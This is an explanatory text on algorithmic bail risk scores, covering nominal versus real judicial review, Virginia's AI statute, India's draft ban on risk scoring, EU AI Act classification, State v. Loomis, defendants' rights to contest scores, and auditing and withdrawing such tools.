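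One judge interviewed by Yacoby and colleagues reasoned similarly, and might take missed hearings from more than two years ago less seriously if persuaded that the person had since turned their life around, for instance through treatment. The judge imagined doing this in court, where lawyers could provide more information, and not when deciding on paper.

A real review could also have supported the score. If the file had shown that a clerk handed the woman both notices and that she had no explanation for missing court, the judge might have revised the initial view and ordered regular check-ins as well as reminders. Whether a missed hearing in a shoplifting case is ever serious enough to justify jail is a separate question that can't be settled with the score.

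### Telling the two apart from the records

Both reviews would produce a signed order. As in Jinhua, the override rate alone wouldn't be enough to tell them apart, and other records are more useful.

| Record | Signs of a nominal review | Signs of a real review |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the decision | Before the hearing, or seconds after the report opens | After the defence has spoken |
| Judge's first view | Missing, or nearly always changed to match the tool | Sometimes kept and sometimes changed, with reasons |
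| Written reasons | The same phrase in case after case | A particular fact and its source |
| Questions at the hearing | None about the facts behind the score | About the entries that added the most points |

None of these signs is conclusive. A judge can paste in a detailed reason, and a short hearing may be enough if everyone agrees on release. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine, since rubber-stamping is most likely there. It also recommends that reviewers' training include cases with known errors, which would let a court see whether its judges notice them.

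The most direct way to test human review is to count the mistakes that judges catch in real cases. Suppose auditors compare 300 score sheets with the original court records and find errors in 20, such as someone else's missed hearing. If the judges had already noticed 14 of those errors, their review was correcting the tool, but if they had noticed only one, the court was relying on a review that hardly worked.

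## What the law requires, how a defendant can challenge a score, and how the tool is audited

A court can check how many of a tool's errors its judges catch, but few laws require it to. Virginia requires only that a person take part in the decision, and it allows objections. A draft in India would ban risk scores from the courts. The European Union allows them under detailed rules, most of which don't apply until December 2027.

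### Virginia: a person must take part

Virginia's statute has been in force since 1 July 2025. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) covers decisions from pretrial detention to parole and sets three rules:

- the judge or other official in charge of the decision must make it;
- nobody may make it "without the involvement of a human decision-maker";
- the use of a tool's recommendation or prediction is subject to "any challenge or objection permitted by law".

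The definition of a tool includes any "machine-based system or algorithm" that generates recommendations or predictions, so it covers simple points scores as well as machine learning.

The bill was stricter when Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced it in January 2025. That version, Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), required a qualified person to approve a tool's output before anyone used it, and to record the output and the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it. An auditor could have used those records to tell a real review from a nominal one. The version that both chambers first passed, Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), dropped the record-keeping requirement and instead barred decisions made "solely on the basis of" a tool's output. The governor replaced that sentence with the one about human involvement, and lawmakers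 accepted the change by 96 votes to 0 and 40 to 0, according to the legislation tracker Plural (2025).

The earlier wording used "solely", which restricts the reasons for a decision. The statute in force uses "involvement", which restricts only who makes it. If a magistrate saw a high score in a report and ordered detention without reading anything else, the defendant could have argued under the earlier wording that the magistrate relied solely on a prediction. This argument fails under the current statute because a human was involved.

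Losing the earlier rule against relying solely on the score removes less protection than it seems to, because a magistrate could satisfy that rule by also mentioning the charge. Virginia's general bail statute, section 19.2-120, also lists facts that the official must consider, so a defendant might still be able to appeal against an order based on a score alone.

The governor also narrowed the clause on challenges. The clause had covered both the use of the tool and its output, and Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025) confirms that the amendment removed the reference to use. A lawyer can still object that a client's score is wrong. It is less clear whether a lawyer can object to the court's use of the tool in general, though evidence that a tool predicts badly should count against any score it produces. The clause refers only to challenges that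 the law already permits, and it gives the defence no right to see the inputs or the formula.

Hayes told Pope, in *State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, that the aim was to prevent "over-reliance" on the tools. The final wording does little about that, since a judge who always follows the score still counts as involved. WMRA (2025), a public radio station, reported before the governor acted that the bill would forbid decisions based solely on AI, but that rule never took effect.

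### India: a ban that is still a draft

In June 2026 the Supreme Court of India published draft regulations for AI in all the country's courts. A committee headed by Justice P.S. Narasimha prepared them, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*. The full draft accompanies the Court's notice *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), which moved the deadline for comments to 15 July.

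The draft defines risk scoring as using an AI system to give someone a number or category that purports to estimate the probability of future behaviour, such as failing to appear in court or committing an offence. Regulation 20 bans risk scoring "for any purpose in Court processes", including assessing flight risk and eligibility for bail. It also bans using AI to predict the future conduct of accused people. A judge could not avoid either ban by treating the score as only advice, and no authority could grant an exception.

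The draft otherwise contains a presumption in favour of responsible adoption of AI, with uses such as translation, transcription and legal research, according to Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*. But regulation 16 also prohibits AI that predicts the outcome of disputes, which would seem to keep the Indian bail-ruling models described earlier out of the courts.

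Under regulation 21, the court's AI Secretariat receives reports of breaches and puts them before a committee of judges. After an enquiry, the committee orders whatever remedy it thinks appropriate, which can include suspending the system. The regulation sets no fixed penalty and does not cancel a bail order that relied on a banned score. Under regulation 52, a person harmed by a banned use can apply to the court that used the system, and the court can make "appropriate orders". But the person must first find out that the court used the score, and the court may not disclose it.

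The ban also has gaps. It applies to courts but not to the police, and it is unclear whether a judge could consider a score that the police had calculated for their own use. The draft's definition of AI refers to a machine-based system that "infers, learns, and generates" predictions, so it probably would not cover a clerk adding up PSA-style points by hand, although the effect on the defendant could be the same.

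The best argument for a ban is that none of the Indian studies described earlier recorded what people did after release, so nobody can yet show that a score would work in India. But a ban "for any purpose" is broader than that argument justifies, because it would also stop a court from using a score only to release people, or to look for needless detentions, in a country where most prisoners are awaiting trial. If better evidence appeared, the regulations would have to change before a court could try such a score on real cases.

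The draft rules do not seem to have taken effect. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reported in July that an association of Supreme Court advocates had urged caution about AI in the courts, and on 24 November the Hindi newspaper Jagran still called the rules a draft. Even after adoption, the chief justice of each High Court would decide when the rules take effect in that court's jurisdiction.

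Former Chief Justice D.Y. Chandrachud took a similar position on 28 November 2026, as reported by Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*. He proposed five tests for AI in court:

1. Human judges keep control of judicial decisions.
2. Nobody uses AI probability scores in matters of personal liberty.
3. Litigants know when a court uses AI in their case.
4. The technology reaches people without digital access.
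5. Secure systems protect sensitive court data.

In his view, courts should not use a tool that fails any of these tests. A bail score fails the second, however accurate it is. As reported, none of the five tests concerns accuracy, so a transcription program that makes many mistakes could pass them all. The speech has no legal force, but it shows that a former head of the court supports the draft's ban.

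### The European Union: which category a bail tool falls into

The European Union (2024) lists high-risk uses of AI in Annex III of its AI Act, and two entries could cover a bail tool. Point 6(d) covers systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case.

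The category seems to depend on who uses the tool and what it predicts. The European Union's definition of law enforcement includes prosecution, so point 6(d) would cover a prosecutor's office that scores suspects for reoffending before asking for detention. A judge who uses a score to decide whether the legal grounds for detention exist is applying the law to a particular case, which fits point 8(a). Point 8(a) also fits a failure-to-appear score better, since missing a hearing is not always an offence.

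The European Commission has not confirmed this reading. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) come with draft examples for point 8(a), published on its AI Act help site. These include software that drafts judgments or selects precedents, but no bail tool. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

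A developer is unlikely to avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that a judge makes the final decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not affect classification under the draft guidelines. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, and predicting a defendant's behaviour from personal data is profiling.

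A points score might fall outside the EU AI Act for a different reason. The Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. The PSA's points came from data, but the software courts use only adds them up. So the EU rules, like India's ban, might cover boosted trees but not the kind of tool courts use most.

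Public bodies must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries for law enforcement go into a section closed to the public. The public would therefore be able to see a bail tool's entry if the tool came under point 8(a), but not if it came under 6(d).

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A bail court normally has such facts, because police have arrested someone for a particular act. A tool that ignored those facts and scored people only on age and address would be much harder to defend.

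### What Article 14 asks for, and from when

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

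This is more demanding than Virginia's rule. A judge who has three minutes and no access to the old court file is "involved" under Virginia's rule, but a lawyer could argue that the court has not given that judge the support Article 26 requires. Still, Article 14 is mostly about what the reviewer is able to do, so a court could meet it on paper even if its judges never disagreed with the score. The Act requires two people to verify a result only for certain biometric identification systems, not for bail scores.

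An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements for bail tools until 2 December 2027. A table from the law firm Arthur Cox gives that date for all Annex III systems, including those in law enforcement and justice. The amendment set a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

### Decisions by a machine alone

A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, already restricts automated decisions in criminal matters. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state can make exceptions by law, but it must at least give the person the right to human intervention. The article also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin or religion.

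The wording has the same weakness as Virginia's earlier text, because a judge's signature might seem enough to stop a decision being "solely" automated. The Court of Justice took a stricter view in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract.

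That case concerned the general data protection law, which doesn't cover criminal cases, so a bail court might not follow the ruling. If it did, how often judges follow the score would also matter legally. In a court where judges adopted 997 of every 1,000 recommendations, a defendant could argue that the tool was making the decisions. The court could reply that its judges would have decided the same way without the tool, but it would need evidence, such as a record of each judge's view before they saw the score.

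### What a defendant needs to contest a score

A defendant can't contest a score without knowing that it exists. Illinois has one of the clearest American rules on disclosure and challenge. Its bail statute requires that defence counsel receive the information and scoring system behind any risk score the court uses, and it allows the defendant to challenge the tool's validity and present evidence. New York requires the authorities to hand over a completed assessment on written request, which is less useful at a hearing held within a day of arrest.

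The next step is to check the inputs. Suppose a man has one earlier conviction, and his PSA report lists two missed hearings in the past year. That makes five points and a failure-to-appear score of 5. If one of the missed hearings belongs to someone with the same name, he should have three points and a score of 4. If both do, he should have one point and a score of 2. He can prove such a mistake only if the report gives the date and case number of each missed hearing, because his lawyer can't check an entry that just says "Two or more failures to appear".

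A defendant also needs any error in his record corrected before the judge decides, but a formal request to amend a criminal record can take weeks. A court could instead let the judge immediately request a new score that leaves out any entry the defendant credibly disputes and staff can't confirm. This would sometimes help a defendant who was lying, but the clerk could check the file the next day, and the court could call him back if the entry was correct.

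The PSA's formula is public, so anyone can work out how much an error matters. When a formula is secret, a defendant may be able to prove that an input is wrong but not that it changed the result. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has described how this happened to Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner seeking parole. He found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment but couldn't show how much it had affected his score, because the company kept the weights secret.

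The right to have a machine-learning model run again with corrected facts would help a defendant challenge a score. Publishing the model's formula would not be enough, because a lawyer cannot work through hundreds of decision trees during a bail hearing. For a broader challenge, such as showing that the score predicts poorly for people like the defendant, an expert would also need the validation results.

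### Trade secrets

Vendors want to keep their formulas secret because competitors could copy them. A court can protect that commercial interest by letting the defence lawyer and an expert see the formula under an order not to disclose it. Another argument for secrecy is that defendants would cheat if they knew the formula. This has some force for questionnaires, where defendants can change their answers, but little for criminal records, where they can't change past convictions. Many courts already use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose formula is public.

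Section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code, enacted in 2019, opens the records used to build and validate a pretrial tool to public inspection. It entitles defendants to review the data and calculations behind their own scores, and bars the tool's developers and users from citing trade secrets to block disclosure in a criminal or civil case.

EU law is less direct. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice applied the General Data Protection Regulation and held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. For high-risk systems, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but no right to see the formula.

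### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American case on secret scores is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision about sentencing, not bail. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high-risk COMPAS rating when refusing probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

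Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS wrongly took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It rejected the secrecy argument because the score came largely from public records and his own answers, which he could check. It answered the argument about individualized sentencing by noting that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

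The court's reasoning on secrecy is weak, because Loomis could check the answers but not how each one affected his score. The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain the other factors that support the sentence. Each report must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minorities.

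A warning like that gives a judge a reason to distrust the score but no idea how much to discount it. A local failure rate for each score would be more useful, but calculating one requires the local validation that Wisconsin lacked.

*Loomis* does not bind bail courts. If a bail court adopted the main limit in *Loomis*, it could never detain someone on the basis of a high score alone. The case for disclosure is arguably stronger before trial, because the defendant is still legally innocent and has far less time to find errors. Not all American courts have accepted secrecy at sentencing. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court held that a judge had violated a man's right to due process by denying him access to the full risk assessment used to set his probation conditions.

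### Rulings on pretrial tools

Pretrial rulings have mostly dealt with other issues, partly because the PSA's formula is public. In *State v. Mercedes* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a recommendation against release can't justify detention by itself if it rests only on the type of charge, not on the PSA's scores. The exception is for the few very serious charges where the statute presumes detention. A defence lawyer should therefore ask whether a recommendation comes from the score or from the local grid, because the arguments against the two are different.

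Suing the developer is difficult. In 2017 a man was shot dead in New Jersey, allegedly by someone a court had released a few days earlier in another case. The victim's mother sued the foundation behind the PSA, arguing that the tool was a defective product, but a federal appeals court ruled in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) that it was not a "product" under the state's liability law. The same reasoning would presumably defeat a claim by a defendant jailed partly because of a faulty score. If neither victims nor defendants can sue on this basis, regular audits matter more.

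### An audit before the tool goes live

The court should first run the tool on its own cases for some months without showing judges the scores. India's draft provides for such tests for the AI it permits, and forbids using the results in real decisions. Auditors can then check the ranking, calibration, errors for each group and consistency of staff scoring, using the methods described earlier.

Measuring a tool's false positive rate for one group of defendants takes more cases than a small county may expect. To measure a rate of about 20% to within five percentage points, auditors need roughly 250 people from the group who were released and complied. If the group makes up a tenth of all defendants, judges release 80% of its members, and 75% of those released comply, the court needs about 4,200 cases. A county with 1,000 cases a year would have to use old records or share data with its neighbours.

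The auditor should be independent of the vendor and of the officials who chose the tool. The EU lets developers in this area certify their own systems, although a public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one. India's draft requires "in-house" audits and forbids sharing the code or data with outsiders for an audit outside the court's premises. That protects confidential records, but the institution that approved a system would also audit it. The wording may allow an independent expert to do the audit on the premises, which would be a sensible compromise.

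### Yearly checks and published errors

The court should compare the tool's predictions with new outcomes every year. Suppose the score sheet gives a 43% chance of a missed hearing, and judges release 200 people with that score. If the estimate is right, about 86 of them should miss a hearing, though chance variation means the number would usually fall anywhere between 72 and 100. If only 60 do, the estimate is too high, and the court should correct it before judges use it to jail another defendant.

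California's Senate Bill 36, passed in 2019, requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years, which is too infrequent for a court that has just introduced text-message reminders. The law is better on openness, because agencies must publish the tool's factors, weights and validation studies, and the state's Judicial Council must report each year on outcomes and potential biases. New York requires regular revalidation and makes the studies and underlying data, with names removed, available on request.

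Published figures should include the false positive and false negative rates for each group, with the number of people used to calculate each rate. Rates based only on released defendants can mislead, so the figures should also show how much the rates could change if detained people were included.

### Incident reports

Yearly averages can hide a serious mistake in a single case. In San Francisco in 2017, staff left an earlier jail sentence out of a man's PSA calculation, and a judge released him days before police arrested him over a killing. The error came to light because of the killing. If staff had instead added a jail sentence he never served, he might have stayed in jail, and the error would not have drawn press attention.

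A useful reporting rule therefore covers any error that could have changed a recommendation, in either direction and whether or not anyone was hurt. India's draft comes close, since it counts a substantial risk of harm as an incident and requires staff to immediately report errors that could have legal consequences. The EU's rule is narrower because developers must report only serious incidents, generally within 15 days, though these include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

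| Duty | Virginia | India's draft, for permitted AI | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Other US states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test before use** | No | Impact assessment | Developer's own assessment, plus a rights assessment by the public body | New York requires validation |
| **Repeat the test** | No | At least yearly | Continuing monitoring, with no fixed interval for revalidation | California: every three years; New York and Illinois: regularly |
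| **Publish errors by group** | No | Yearly report on audits, not specifically by group | No | California: yearly report on potential biases |
| **Report incidents** | No | Immediately | Serious incidents only | Not in the statutes described here |
| **Suspend a faulty tool** | No | A committee of judges can order it | The user must suspend a system that appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Not in the statutes described here |

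### When to withdraw the tool

A court should decide what would make it stop using a tool before it has spent years and money on it. It could suspend a score if

- the score ranks people in some sizeable group no better than chance;
- the printed percentages are clearly wrong and nobody has corrected them within three months;
- more than, say, 2% of score sheets contain an error that changes the recommendation;
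- the vendor refuses to let the court or the defence rerun a disputed case.

Pennington County's failure-to-appear score would have met the first condition because of its results for Native American defendants. The county could have dropped that score and kept the one for new arrests, much as Multnomah County left the violence flag off its reports.

Judges also need a procedure to follow once the tool is withdrawn. India's draft requires courts to keep a manual fallback and test it periodically. In a bail court, the fallback could simply be longer hearings and reminders for everyone released, although the court would have to find the time.

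Withdrawing a tool does not help people already in jail. If an audit finds that the software counted old missed hearings as recent ones, the court should recalculate the score of everyone still detained, tell their lawyers, and offer a new hearing to anyone whose recommendation changes. India's draft would leave it to the person harmed to apply, but someone in jail is unlikely to know that the software was wrong.
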